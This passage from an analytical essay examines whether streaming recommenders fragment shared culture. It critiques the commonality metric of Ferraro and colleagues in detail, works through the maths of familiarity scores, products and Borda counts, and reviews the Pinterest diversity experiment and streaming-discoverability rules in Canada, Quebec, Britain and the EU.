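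Differences between services are harder to explain. *Disrupted Routines Anticipate Musical Exploration* (2023) uses the Jaccard index to compare countries' Top 100 charts on Deezer and Spotify, and describes Deezer's as more local. The two services offer similar amounts of music, so catalogue size is unlikely to explain the difference. Their recommenders might contribute to it, but the services also attract different users.

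Charts also differ in how quickly they change. In the United States and Germany, albums stayed on the chart for an average of about 13 weeks in 1990 but only 5 in 2014–15, according to *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019). This change began long before streaming, and the British and Dutch charts showed no clear trend. The recent complaint is that charts change too slowly. Welsh (2026), in *Pop's Slump Continues Into 2026 as Global Charts Remain Stagnant*, reports that songs from the current year accounted for 3.5% of Spotify's Global Top 50 in January 2026, down from 26% a year earlier. A slower chart gives people more time to hear the same songs, so stagnation could increase the overlap in what they hear.

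### More works, most of them unheard

Cheaper production has greatly increased the supply of music. Distributors delivered an average of 106,000 tracks a day to streaming services in 2025, and the total reached 253 million. But 88% of those 253 million tracks had 1,000 plays or fewer during the year. Luminate groups tracks by number of plays, and even if each of these tracks had the maximum for its group, together they would account for less than 1% of the world's 5.1 trillion streams. Most new tracks therefore can't have taken much of the audience away from hits.

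In Luminate's figures, about 541,000 moderately popular tracks, with between 1 million and 50 million plays each, made up 0.2% of the catalogue and had 49.4% of all streams. Compared with 2024, about 1,000 more tracks passed 50 million plays, while two fewer passed a billion. This resembles the shift towards middle-tail titles at Netflix, but the figures can't show whether recommenders caused it.

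Aridor and colleagues cite similar evidence for books, from a study which found that middle-tail books make up a larger share of the selection in online bookshops than in physical ones. Physical shops have limited space and have to leave out many of these books, so the difference would exist even if online shops recommended nothing.

The number of new television programmes has recently fallen. Luminate counts 517 premieres in the United States in the first half of 2026, compared with 930 in 2022. But the major American platforms also offer about 19,000 older titles, which attract nearly four times as many viewing hours as the 7,000 originals. Because old programmes remain available, audiences can keep fragmenting even as studios make fewer new ones.

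### AI-generated works

AI makes songs even cheaper to produce. Large record companies and their distributors supplied 3.8% of new tracks in 2025, down from 8% a year earlier. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* notes that some in the industry link the large volume of other uploads to AI.

AI music's measured share of listening is still tiny. AI artists had nearly 300 million streams in 2025, according to Songfacts' *Global music streams hit 5 trillion in 2025*, or about 0.006% of the world's total. The true share is probably higher, because this count is unlikely to include AI-made tracks that nobody has identified. Even so, AI music's audience is far too small to explain changes that began decades earlier.

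An AI-generated song can also become a shared hit. An act called Xania Monet had 125 million of those streams and reached the top 30 of an American radio chart. Overlap depends more on how many people hear a song than on who or what made it.

Works made for one person are different. Spotify now lets users generate their own podcasts, and MIDiA Research's *The Music Industry's Personalization Paradox* (2026) expects that music could follow. Nobody else hears such a work unless its user shares it. If a fraction *g* of all plays moves to private works and the rest stay distributed as before, then

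$$\text{HHI}_{\text{new}} \approx (1-g)^2\,\text{HHI}_{\text{old}}$$

because two random plays can match only if both are of works that other people also play. If 10% of listening became private, the chance of a match would fall by 19%. Ordinary personalisation can't remove overlap this directly, because it still chooses from works that anyone can play. The usual charts might also miss the change, since a private podcast may never enter the databases that track commercial recordings.

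### Separating streaming from its recommender

The Netflix experiment holds most of the other causes constant. Both groups could watch the same catalogue on demand, and both could use social media, so the difference between them came from the recommender. But everyone in the experiment already had Netflix, so it doesn't measure how much people's viewing changed when they first subscribed.

*Changing Their Tune* (2017), which *Navigating Discoverability in the Digital Era* (2024) cites, examines how music consumption and discovery change when people adopt streaming. A before-and-after comparison of this kind measures the combined effect of everything streaming offers, including a huge catalogue, no charge per song and recommendations. People also choose when to subscribe, perhaps because they already want to explore more music. The research summary from the Marketing Science Institute links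 wider listening to streaming as a whole, but links greater similarity between listeners to the algorithms. If this is right, personalisation does not cause every change in listening that follows a subscription.

The simulated switch from Netflix's recommender to a list of hits suggests that personalisation could still have a large effect within a service. But Netflix accounts for 9% of video viewing in British homes, so even a large change there would directly affect only a small part of what people watch.

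The causes of fragmentation interact, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. Suppose the top ten titles would get 40% of viewing with a small catalogue and no personalisation, 35% with a large catalogue alone, 38% with personalisation alone, and 20% with both. Removing personalisation would then restore 15 of the 20 lost percentage points, and shrinking the catalogue would restore 18. These add up to more than 20 because each cause increases the effect of the other. Personalisation does little when there are only a few titles, and viewers may never find most of a large catalogue without help.

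### Hits on personalised services

Some recent works have reached very large audiences on personalised services. The animated film *KPop Demon Hunters* came out on Netflix in June 2025 and averaged 24.4 million viewers on British television sets by the end of the year, equivalent to more than a third of the population. It was the most-watched title of 2025. However, the figure is a cumulative average, so a child who watched the film five times probably counts more than once.

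These cases refute the strong claim that personalisation makes mass audiences impossible. They do not show that people have as much in common as they used to, because the audience for the year's biggest hit is little evidence of how people watch the thousands of other titles. Ofcom's list for 2025 has eight titles above 10 million viewers, but this number is not comparable with the 10 programmes in 2022, because the 2025 list includes only the most-watched episode of each title and counts viewing over many months.

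They also do not show that recommenders are weak, since popularity bias or a promotion to all Netflix members could have helped a film like this. Other mass audiences did not need a recommender. For example, England's World Cup semi-final on 15 July 2026 had a peak audience of 24 million across the BBC's platforms.

A hit's share of plays can also understate how many people know it. "Golden", from the film's soundtrack, had 656 million audio streams in the United States in 2025, or about 0.05% of the total. That is about two of the roughly 4,100 streams per resident. The figure would be the same if every resident had played the song twice or if a tenth of them had played it twenty times. Researchers need the number of different listeners to distinguish these cases, and the charts don't report it.

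Counting sales can have the opposite problem. Taylor Swift's *The Life of a Showgirl* had the biggest first week of any album, with over 4 million units in the United States. But about 71% of its units for the year were purchases, and its songs had only 0.15% of the year's audio streams. The album was out for just three months of 2025, but these figures still suggest that the record depended heavily on devoted fans, some of whom may have bought several copies.

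### Is everything the same, or is nothing shared?

In *Temperature Zero for Culture*, Leek (2026) argues that everything is becoming the same. Leek compared the mix of cuisines on 640 London high streets and found that pairs of streets share almost half their food profile on average. The comparison is by category, so two streets with different Italian restaurants count as partly alike, even if nobody has eaten at both. It is also a single snapshot, so it can't show that the streets are becoming more similar.

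Leek blames algorithms whose predictions stay close to the average when someone's taste is uncertain. This is a fair description of popularity bias, but Leek also argues that more data doesn't solve the problem, because the safest prediction is always a "conditional mean". That seems wrong, because a conditional mean is the average for people with the same known history, and it can move further from the general average as a service collects more data about someone. The Netflix experiment is also evidence against Leek's claim.

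MIDiA Research argues that personalised listening leaves people with too little to talk about. In its survey from late 2025, only about a third of 16- to 19-year-olds discussed music with friends or family at least once a month, fewer than in any other age group except people over 65. They also streamed music for more hours than any other age group. But the survey measured how often people discuss music, and friends can play the same songs without discussing them. Because it compared age groups at one time, it also can't show whether today's teenagers talk about music less than earlier ones did.

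Songs could sound more alike even as fewer people hear each one, so complaints of sameness and of fragmentation could both be true. But recent American data does not show listeners converging on one genre or language. R&B and hip-hop's share of Billboard 200 album consumption fell from 41% in the first half of 2023 to 30% in the first half of 2026, while Latin and country music gained, according to Luminate. English-language songs' share of streams of the top 10,000 tracks fell from 88.8% in 2023 to 87.1% in early 2026. Songs within each genre may still have become more alike, but establishing that would require an analysis of the music itself.

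## Commonality: a measure of exposure across a whole population

Charts and overlap scores can show how widely people share works, but they treat all works as interchangeable. Ferraro and colleagues wanted a number that would show whether a recommender supports cultural citizenship, so they designed commonality to depend on what people share. Commonality is the probability that every user becomes familiar with chosen categories of content, such as West African films or books by women.

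*Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) introduced the metric and tested it on films. The longer 2023 paper added music and books and changed part of the formula. A journal published the work a year later as *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content to Strengthen Cultural Citizenship* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024).

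### Familiarity with a category

Human editors first choose the categories. The metric then estimates how familiar each user's list would make them with each one. If a user looks at the first *k* titles, their familiarity is the share of the category that they have seen. This is recall, with the category in place of the titles the user likes:

$$R_{ug}(k) = \frac{\text{titles from category } g \text{ among the first } k}{|D_g|}$$

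Here |*D*| is the number of titles in the category. Nobody knows where each user will stop looking, so Ferraro and colleagues borrow a browsing model from research on search engines. After each title, the user continues to the next with probability *γ*, called patience, and otherwise stops. The chance of stopping at place *k* is therefore

$$\Pr(k) = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}$$

and familiarity is the recall that the user can expect on average:

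$$F_{ug} = \sum_{k} \Pr(k)\,R_{ug}(k)$$

Suppose a category has two films, a user's list has them in places 1 and 3, and patience is 0.8:

| User stops at | Probability | Share of the category seen |
|---|---|---|
| Place 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Place 2 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Place 3 or later | 0.64 | 1 |

Familiarity is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.82.

There is a shorter way to calculate this. A user reaches place *r* with probability *γ* to the power *r* – 1, so familiarity is the chance of reaching a title, averaged over all titles in the category:

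$$F_{ug} = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{i \in g} \gamma^{\,r_{ui}-1}$$

In the example, this gives (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82 again.

The shorter formula also shows that large categories can never score highly. With a patience of 0.9, people look at ten titles on average. If a category has 100 films, familiarity is only about 0.10 even when the service puts all of them at the top of the list. Most people would call someone who had just seen ten West African films fairly familiar with West African cinema. *F* is the share of the category that a user can expect to come across, although Ferraro and colleagues treat it as the probability that the user is familiar with the category.

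Commonality also doesn't depend on whether the user likes or plays the titles, so someone who scrolls past a film counts as having encountered it. This matters because exposure can change much more than consumption does, as it did in the Netflix experiment.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

The commonality of a category is the product of all users' familiarity:

$$C_g = \prod_{u} F_{ug}$$

Two systems with the same average can have very different products:

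| | User 1 | User 2 | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| System B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

An average lets one user's high familiarity make up for another's low familiarity. Multiplying the users' familiarity values makes this harder, so System A scores almost three times as high as System B.

The product equals the probability that everyone becomes familiar only if users browse independently. If two people always browse together and each has a 0.5 chance of becoming familiar, the chance that both do is 0.5, but the product is 0.25. This convenient assumption of independence doesn't suit the study of shared culture very well, since people often hear about things from each other.

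With many users, the product becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. If each of 6,040 users has a familiarity of 0.5, commonality is about 10⁻¹⁸¹⁸. Even with a familiarity of 0.99 each, it is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. Ferraro and colleagues therefore use the logarithm, which puts systems in the same order:

$$\log C_g = \sum_{u} \log F_{ug}$$

### Combining the categories

In 2022, Ferraro and colleagues averaged commonality over the categories, but one category can dominate this average. If one category's commonality is 10⁻⁵⁰ and another's is 10⁻³⁰⁰, the second value has practically no effect on the mean.

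The 2023 paper instead uses a Borda count, which is also a voting method. For each category, the system with the highest commonality gets 1 point, the next gets 2, and so on. The system with the fewest points across all categories wins.

This stops any one category from dominating, but a system's score then depends on which other systems are in the comparison. Suppose System A beats System B on African films and on films by women, while B beats A on independent films. A has 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points and B has 5, so A wins. Now add two more systems:

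| | African films | Films by women | Independent films | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

B now beats A, although neither has changed and C and D both do worse than A and B. Borda points are also unsuitable for tracking one service over time, because they stay the same if all the systems improve together. Ferraro and colleagues hope to track commonality over the years, which would require the scores for each category.

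The Borda count also removes any effect of the number of titles in a category, because that number reduces every system's familiarity scores by the same factor and so can't change their order. Counting the titles people reach would therefore produce the same final result as recall.

### Tests on films, music and books

Ferraro and colleagues tested the metric on three public datasets:

| | MovieLens | Last.fm | LibraryThing |
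|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | films | music | books |
| **Users** | 6,040 | 18,711 | 7,279 |
| **Items** | about 3,900 | 28,341 | 37,232 |
| **Regional categories** | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| **Other categories** | female directors, independent, LGBT, transgender, not in English | female artists, non-binary artists | female authors, LGBT, independent, environment, multicultural and race |

The researchers chose these categories themselves, although they envisage editors making the choice. Only 2,712 music items belonged to any category, compared with 8,171 book items.

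They ranked recommenders by commonality and by eleven existing metrics, then used Kendall's *τ* to compare the commonality ranking with each of the others. Kendall's *τ* is the share of pairs of recommenders that two metrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it ranges from –1 to 1. A high value would suggest that commonality adds little to the existing metric.

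| Correlation with commonality | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | –0.119 | 0.512 | 0.053 |
| Recall | –0.138 | 0.574 | 0.043 |
| NDCG | –0.205 | 0.450 | 0.072 |
| Fairness: disparate exposure | 0.721 | 0.326 | 0.763 |
| Fairness: absolute divergence | 0.339 | 0.605 | –0.647 |
| Intra-list distance | 0.730 | 0.853 | 0.782 |
| Profile distance | 0.702 | 0.822 | 0.763 |

Intra-list distance measures how much the titles in one user's list differ from each other in genre. Profile distance measures how much those titles differ from ones the user already likes.

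Precision is a poor guide to commonality. For films and books the two are almost unrelated, so a service that chose its recommender by precision could end up with high or low commonality. For music, the more precise recommenders tended to have higher commonality. But that result is based on only 12 recommenders, ten of which were five algorithms each trained on two versions of the data. With 12 recommenders, two unrelated metrics could easily have a correlation of 0.4 in either direction by chance.

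The evidence of a conflict between accuracy and commonality is weaker in the 2023 paper than in the original 2022 paper. In 2022, the correlation between commonality and NDCG for films was –0.45. The most accurate system had very low commonality, much lower than that of a random ranking of films. Ferraro and colleagues concluded that choosing the more accurate of the existing systems would harm commonality. In 2023, the correlation for films was only –0.21, and for music it was positive. The film data appear to be the same in both papers, so the switch from a mean to a Borda count probably explains much of the change. If so, the size of the conflict depends a lot on how researchers combine the categories.

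### How new is the measurement?

The correlations with intra-list distance weaken the claim that commonality captures something existing metrics miss. If there are no ties, values of 0.730, 0.853 and 0.782 mean that the two metrics agree on about 87%, 93% and 89% of pairs of recommenders. Someone choosing among these recommenders could have used intra-list distance, which needs no editors, and reached nearly the same ranking. The correlations with intra-list distance and profile distance remained high when Ferraro and colleagues kept only some of the items in the largest category, and when they cut all categories to a similar size.

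They reply that these metrics measure exposure to the promoted content "on average", while commonality measures it "simultaneously". They also note that the correlations vary between datasets and are well short of perfect.

The two-user example shows that a mean and a product can disagree. To find out whether they disagree about real recommenders, researchers would have to compare commonality with average familiarity, which is not among the eleven metrics. In a later paper, *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), Diaz, one of the team, ranked 21 film recommenders and 21 book recommenders by several ways of combining users' scores. One was the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* users' scores, which ranks systems exactly as the product does. The published correlations imply that the geometric mean and the ordinary average put at least 93% of pairs of book recommenders and at least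 71% of pairs of film recommenders in the same order. For some data, then, multiplying scores instead of averaging them may make little practical difference, but these scores measured accuracy, not familiarity, so the result may not carry over.

A better defence of commonality is that it and intra-list distance can move in opposite directions when a service strongly promotes one category. If two titles count as different only when they belong to different categories, a list of nothing but West African films has the highest possible familiarity with that category and the lowest possible intra-list distance. The recommenders in the correlation tests did not promote categories, and those that recommended the least mainstream titles probably scored well on both metrics for that reason alone. Commonality may therefore be more useful for judging systems designed to promote particular content than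 for choosing among ordinary ones.

Ferraro and colleagues show that an existing fairness metric also multiplies across users. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare each user's mix of categories with an equal mix. But it multiplies each category's share of the list, whereas commonality uses the share of the category that the user sees. If a user looks at ten titles and two belong to a category, the category has 20% of the list whether it contains two titles or 200, but the user has seen all of it in the first case and 1% of it in the second. The correlation between this metric and commonality was 0.616 for films and 0.698 for music but only 0.062 for books, so the two metrics are not interchangeable.

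### Missing labels and missing users

Category labels are often incomplete, especially for obscure works. To see how much this matters, Ferraro and colleagues removed labels at random and ranked the recommenders again. The ranking by commonality changed only slightly, because the missing labels affected all the recommenders similarly. Rankings by most of the fairness, diversity and novelty metrics changed more.

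Real gaps are unlikely to be random, though, and the test doesn't cover non-random ones. An artist from Chad with few listeners is probably more likely to lack a country label than a star from Nigeria. A recommender would then get no credit for helping people find the less-known artist, but would still get credit for recommending only the star.

Ferraro and colleagues also drew random samples of 10% to 90% of users and checked whether the recommenders kept the same order. They report that commonality is robust to missing users. This finding applies to the order of the systems, not the size of the score, which is a product across users and can fall sharply because of one person's low familiarity. If everyone has a familiarity of 0.5, a tenth of the 6,040 MovieLens users would have a commonality of about 10⁻¹⁸², compared with 10⁻¹⁸¹⁸ for all of them.

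### Sharing a category without sharing a work

Suppose a category has ten West African films, and two users each see five of them:

| | Both see films 1–5 | One sees 1–5, the other 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of each user | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Commonality | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0 |

Commonality is the same whether the two users have seen all the same films or have none in common. The average Jaccard index that Barlacchi and colleagues use and the Fragmentation score in *Recommenders with a mission* both distinguish these cases, because they compare users' lists with each other.

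The log of commonality is a sum in which each term depends on only one user's list, so, like a per-user metric, it can't detect overlap between lists. Commonality is therefore closer to an average of individual scores than its name suggests. It differs from precision in that it ignores users' tastes and gives extra weight to those with low familiarity.

The random ranking in the 2022 test had much higher commonality than the most accurate recommender, even though random lists give people almost nothing in common. If two users each look at ten films chosen at random from 3,900, the chance that they see any of the same films is only about 1 in 40.

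Whether this is a flaw depends on why sharing matters. Stuart Hall wanted the whole society to know more about the experience of ethnic minorities. Two people could learn about it from different films, so shared familiarity with a category may be enough for that purpose. But Ana and Ben, the friends who would like to discuss a comedy, need to have seen the same one.

High familiarity guarantees some overlap. If two people have each seen 90% of a category, their overlap must be at least 80% of the category. But if each has seen less than 50%, they may have seen none of the same items, and familiarity with large categories will usually be far below 50%.

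Editors could solve much of the problem by choosing small categories. If a category contains a single film, commonality is the probability that everybody comes across that film, so it measures shared works. With ten films, commonality could still be high if some people saw one half and the rest saw the other, but a service could also report the average Jaccard index for those ten films.

### One neglected user, or a million

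Ferraro and colleagues call the product "very conservative" because a single user with low familiarity lowers it. If that user's list contains nothing from the category, their familiarity is zero, and so is the commonality of the whole service. A service that made 999,999 of its million users highly familiar with the category could then score the same as one that never recommended the category to anybody.

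A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so researchers often replace zeros with a small number. Diaz uses 0.00001. Few people would notice this choice, but it can make a neglected user matter very little, when otherwise that user could outweigh everyone else. Suppose one system gives 999 people a familiarity of 0.5 and one person a familiarity of zero, which is replaced with 0.00001. The geometric mean is 0.495, so this system ranks above another that gives all 1,000 people 0.49. Without the replacement, it would score zero and rank below the other system.

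The product also doesn't always favour the system whose worst-off user does best. Diaz compares three people who each score 0.25 with three who score 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The products are about 0.016 and 0.09, so the unequal system wins, even though its worst-off user scores less than half as much. Diaz prefers a rule called leximin, which compares the worst-off users of two systems first and moves on to the next worst-off if they are tied. Leximin fits better than a product with the idea that nobody should be left out, but it could let one very unusual user decide which system is best.

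In *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) propose more generally that evaluators look at how scores are distributed over users instead of relying on averages. For commonality, a chart of everyone's familiarity would show whether a low score came from a few neglected people or from low familiarity across the whole population, which can't be determined once the values are multiplied into a single score.

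The number of users also affects the score. Suppose one service has 1,000 users, each with a familiarity of 0.5, and another has 2,000, each with a familiarity of 0.6. Users of the larger service are more familiar with the category, but its commonality is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁴, compared with 10⁻³⁰¹ for the smaller one. A growing service would similarly seem to get worse every month. The geometric mean solves this, giving 0.6 for the larger service and 0.5 for the smaller. Ferraro and colleagues note the connection with the geometric mean, and the number of users doesn't distort their own comparisons because all the recommenders in each test serve the same users.

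### Equal backgrounds and a single list

Ferraro and colleagues keep the metric simple by assuming that all users start with the same background in the chosen categories and that each looks at exactly one list. They leave more realistic versions to future work.

Neither assumption fits the people who care most about a category. A film enthusiast in Dakar may already have seen every West African film in the catalogue, so a sensible service would recommend something else. The enthusiast would then be scored as having almost no familiarity with West African cinema. The service could raise its score by recommending films the enthusiast has already seen. Ferraro and colleagues argue that showing people familiar content again may help create a shared experience, but acknowledge that people with niche interests may tire of it.

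Looking at only one list per person also misses what happens over time. Two services could each show everyone a tenth of a category every week, with one repeating the same films and the other showing new ones until everyone has come across the whole category after ten weeks. Their weekly scores would be identical. This is an odd limitation for a metric proposed out of concern about cumulative effects. Researchers could reduce it by combining all the lists a person saw over several months.

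### Checking the metric against the world

Engineers can check whether precision predicts what people choose to play, and whether engagement predicts retention. Ferraro and colleagues say they have no such outcome to validate commonality against, so they rely on theory and on comparisons with other metrics. Diaz notes that this is a common difficulty with measures of whole populations, and describes three checks that don't need an outcome:

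- **Content validity:** the definition should match the idea that researchers want to measure.
- **Convergent validity:** the metric should agree with others designed to measure the same thing.
- **Discriminant validity:** the metric should not agree closely with metrics designed to measure something else.

The evidence for commonality's validity is mixed. Its definition is a fairly good match for the aim of reaching everyone, but not for the aim of giving people works in common. None of the eleven metrics in the tests was designed to measure shared familiarity, so there is no direct evidence of convergent validity. Commonality's low correlations with precision for films and books are good evidence that it does not simply measure accuracy. Its high correlations with intra-list distance are evidence against discriminant validity, at least for ordinary recommenders.

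Researchers could test whether commonality predicts real familiarity. For example, they could assign regions to recommenders with high or low commonality for African music, then ask people months later which African artists they recognised. It would be much harder to find out whether greater familiarity strengthened cultural citizenship, which is the reason for measuring commonality.

*A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content*, a later paper by the same team, acknowledges that commonality also "falls short of capturing the reflexivity required of a public". In Michael Warner's account, the members of a public know that others are hearing or watching the same thing. Commonality assumes that a service can mix shared tracks with personal ones, but an ordinary playlist doesn't show which are which. Two services could therefore have the same commonality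 even if only one told its listeners which tracks they shared.

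## Designing for shared exposure, and who decides what is shared

A service that wants its users to have more in common can promote certain kinds of work, put the same title in the same place for everybody, or show people what others are watching. Governments can also require services to promote certain works. Several of these measures could make people familiar with the same kinds of culture without giving them any more works in common.

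### Mixing promoted titles into a personal list

Ferraro and colleagues tested a method called interleaved promotion, which starts from the ranking that an ordinary recommender has produced for a user:

1. Sort the titles in each chosen category by their position in the user's ranking.
2. Combine the categories into one promoted list by taking a title from each in turn.
3. Fill each place in the final list by a random draw. With probability *p*, take the next title from the personal ranking. Otherwise, take the next title from the promoted list.

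If *p* is 1, the user gets the original ranking. If it is 0, all the promoted titles come first.

Suppose the categories are West African films (W1 and W2) and films by women (F1 and F2). Ana's recommender ranks W2 above W1 and F1 above F2, and Ben's does the opposite. Ana's promoted list is therefore W2, F1, W1, F2, and Ben's is W1, F2, W2, F1. Let *p* be 0.5, and suppose the draws happen to alternate for both of them:

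| Place | Drawn from | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | personal ranking | western 1 | thriller 1 |
| 2 | promoted list | W2 | W1 |
| 3 | personal ranking | western 2 | thriller 2 |
| 4 | promoted list | F1 | F2 |

Ana and Ben both now see a West African film and a film by a woman, but they still have no film in common. The method sorts promoted titles by each user's taste, so the lists stay relevant but different. If the service used the order W1, F1, W2, F2 for everyone, Ana and Ben would share two of their four films, and their Jaccard index would rise from 0 to 0.33. The commonality of these four-film lists would not change, because each person would still see one film from each category in the same place.

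Promotion lowers accuracy scores. If the test data record that Ana likes four westerns and nothing else, a list of those four has an NDCG of 1, while the mixed list has 0.59. If Ana would also enjoy W2, the mixed list should score 0.83, but the test can't count W2 unless she has already rated it. Offline tests like this one probably exaggerate how much accuracy falls when a system promotes films that few people have seen.

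When Ferraro and colleagues applied the method to film recommenders, commonality rose and accuracy, measured by NDCG, fell gradually. In most cases, the more accurate of two recommenders stayed more accurate at any given level of commonality, so a service could keep its best recommender and add promotion to it. The researchers plot the trade-off as curves but do not state how much NDCG falls for a given gain in commonality. The gradual fall in accuracy is a more useful finding than the rise in commonality, which is unsurprising because the method promotes the same categories that commonality counts. However, the test used past ratings, and no real viewer saw the lists.

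The random draws are poorly suited to the aim of reaching everyone. With *p* at 0.9, a list of ten has one promoted place on average, but about 35% of lists have none. Those users would see a promoted title only if their own ranking already included it.

### The same place for everyone

Each week, a service could show all its users the same film in third place on the homepage and personalise the rest. Any two users would then have at least one recommendation in common, and they would get it in the same week, which matters if they are going to talk about it.

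People may still ignore the film. At Netflix, two months of updates changed the concentration of recommendations much more than the concentration of plays, so a common slot would probably affect what people are shown more than what they watch.

The number of titles sharing the slot also matters. If one film fills it and 20% of users watch, the chance that two random users have both seen it is 4%. If the service divides the slot among four films and 5% of users watch each, the chance that two users have seen the same one is about 1%. An editor who wants to represent many cultures would do better to show every user each film in turn than to show different films to different people.

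Broadcast channels have always exposed their audiences to the same material. In the late 1990s the BBC rebuilt its main pop station, Radio 1, around a policy called New Music First. The station was to take risks on new British artists and unfamiliar genres that commercial stations neglected, and everyone who tuned in heard the same songs.

Public broadcasters' on-demand services are less uniform. The BBC's iPlayer combines rows that editors choose with rows that an algorithm personalises. The German broadcaster ZDF publishes explanations of its recommendation algorithms and of the metrics it uses to assess them. These explanations let outsiders check a broadcaster's claims, but a metric for variety or catalogue coverage would not measure whether two viewers had come across the same documentary.

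### Letting people know what they share

A chart steers people towards the same works and shows them that others are watching those works too. Netflix's Top 10 row does this for each country. Judging by Music Lab, a chart is an easy way to increase overlap, but it does little to widen the culture people share, because a work must already be popular to appear on it.

A service could instead label its common slot, for example as "this week's film for everyone in Ireland". Ordinary lists don't show which titles are shared, so a label could create the common knowledge that Chwe describes without changing any recommendations.

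Knowing that Ben has the same recommendation might not be enough for Ana. She gains from choosing the comedy only if Ben is more likely than not to watch it, and the recommendation tells her little about what he will do. A message that he has already watched it would be enough, but it would also reveal his viewing, so the service should ask him first.

Labels could also do harm. The follow-up to Music Lab found that songs falsely shown as popular could become popular, so a service that exaggerated its audience figures could create hits. Fans of a fraternity good, whose value depends on who else has it, might lose interest once the service announced that everybody was watching. The case for labels, which Ferraro and colleagues did not test, rests mostly on theory and on experiments with popularity counts.

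### What it costs in engagement

The best field evidence comes from Pinterest, where people browse and save pictures. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* describes an experiment on the pictures that Pinterest suggests when someone clicks on a fashion item. The old system treated skin tone as part of visual similarity, so clicking on a light-skinned person in a summer dress led mostly to more light-skinned people. Pinterest designed the new system to balance four ranges of skin tone, using a statistical model that makes similar pictures less likely to appear together.

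The data cover 638,683 users in six countries in March and April 2023, with about half on each system. Engagement with previously under-represented pictures rose by 15%, while overall activity on the platform did not change. Among people who had looked for diverse content before the experiment, overall engagement rose by 11%. The effects were still there nine months later. Since overall activity did not change, the group that had looked for diverse content was probably small, or other people's engagement fell slightly.

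The researchers, who worked with Pinterest, did not measure how much users' suggestions overlapped. Each user's suggestions moved towards the same mix of skin tones, so they probably became more alike by category, as they would under interleaved promotion, but users did not necessarily see more of the same pictures. Pinterest also had an easier task than a film service would. Someone who wants a summer dress can still find one when a different model is wearing it, but Ben may have no use for a Malian drama when he wants a thriller.

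The same paper cites Sun and colleagues, who found that users of the Chinese shopping company Alibaba engaged and bought less when the company removed personalisation. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that more diverse recommendations led active users to discover more, with no change in overall engagement. It seems that a service can vary its recommendations with little loss of engagement while they remain relevant, but loses much engagement and many sales if it abandons personalisation.

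A common slot falls between these cases. The model of Netflix viewing described earlier predicted that engagement would fall by 12% if everyone got the most popular titles. If the loss were proportional, giving a tenth of the homepage to common titles would reduce engagement by about 1.2%, roughly three times the gain in viewing hours from two months of updates. The actual loss could be smaller if the service replaced only each person's weaker matches, or larger if the common titles were unfamiliar films, which appeal to fewer people than hits do.

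### Canada and Quebec

Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 gives the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, power over how streaming services present Canadian works. In a policy issued on 21 May, the CRTC (2026) defined content as discoverable if it is available and visible to audiences, including people who aren't looking for it. The regulator expects services to put Canadian and Indigenous works in general playlists and recommendations, not only in a separate Canadian section.

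The CRTC set no common targets for visibility, because the industry has no accepted way to measure it. Each service will make its own commitments, starting with baseline measurements, and the CRTC expects to hold its first review after three years of reporting. The rules contributed to the breakdown of trade talks with the United States in August 2026. The CRTC said afterwards that it would go ahead and was still settling the dates, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Diffusion en continu*.

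Quebec's legislature unanimously adopted its own law on French-language works in December 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content* (2025). The law, Québec Official Publisher's *Bill 109* (2025), lets the government set the amount or share of original French-language content that platforms must offer, and make rules about how they recommend, promote and display it. The works can come from anywhere in the world. A company that defies a ministerial order faces a fine of $30,000 to $300,000, and each further day is a separate offence.

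The law was not yet in force in late August 2026, and the province still had to set up an oversight office and write the regulations, according to Geist (2026) in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online*. Geist, a law professor, considers the law unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter, and he expects the federal government to support a court challenge. A few days later the Parti Québécois, campaigning in the provincial election, proposed requiring 30% French-language content on large platforms (Plante, 2026, *Le PQ viserait à imposer 30 % de contenu francophone aux grandes plateformes*).

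Geist also warns that services would meet a quota by cutting English-language titles. This is plausible. Suppose a service has 7,000 titles, 700 of them in French. To reach 30%, it could add 2,000 French titles or drop about 4,700 others. Dropping titles that hardly anyone watches might cost less than licensing new ones, and the service would then meet the quota without anyone watching more French films.

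### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Media Act 2024 requires major television platforms, such as the software on smart TVs, to make public broadcasters' on-demand apps easy to find. It leaves much of the detail to regulations and to a code from Ofcom. The EU's Digital Services Act instead requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. This rule covers YouTube and TikTok, but not services like Netflix, which select their own catalogues.

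| Rule | What it changes | Would people share more works? |
|---|---|---|
| French-language share of a catalogue | what a service offers | probably not by itself |
| Canadian and Quebec rules on promotion | what users see | only if services promote the same titles to many people |
| British prominence rules | which apps viewers notice | possibly, if more viewers choose apps with common editorial rows |
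| EU option without profiling | how a feed selects items | only if many people switch to a feed that is the same for everyone |

The EU option is likely to have the smallest effect. If 5% of users switched to a common list of popular videos, both users would have it in only one of every 400 pairs. A feed of the newest posts from accounts each person follows also doesn't use profiling, but it would still differ between people.

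The Canadian rules could increase overlap, but regulators might not know whether they did. The CRTC suggests that services track impressions, click-through rates and viewing time for Canadian works. Ten million impressions could mean that ten million people were recommended the same singer, or that each was recommended a different one.

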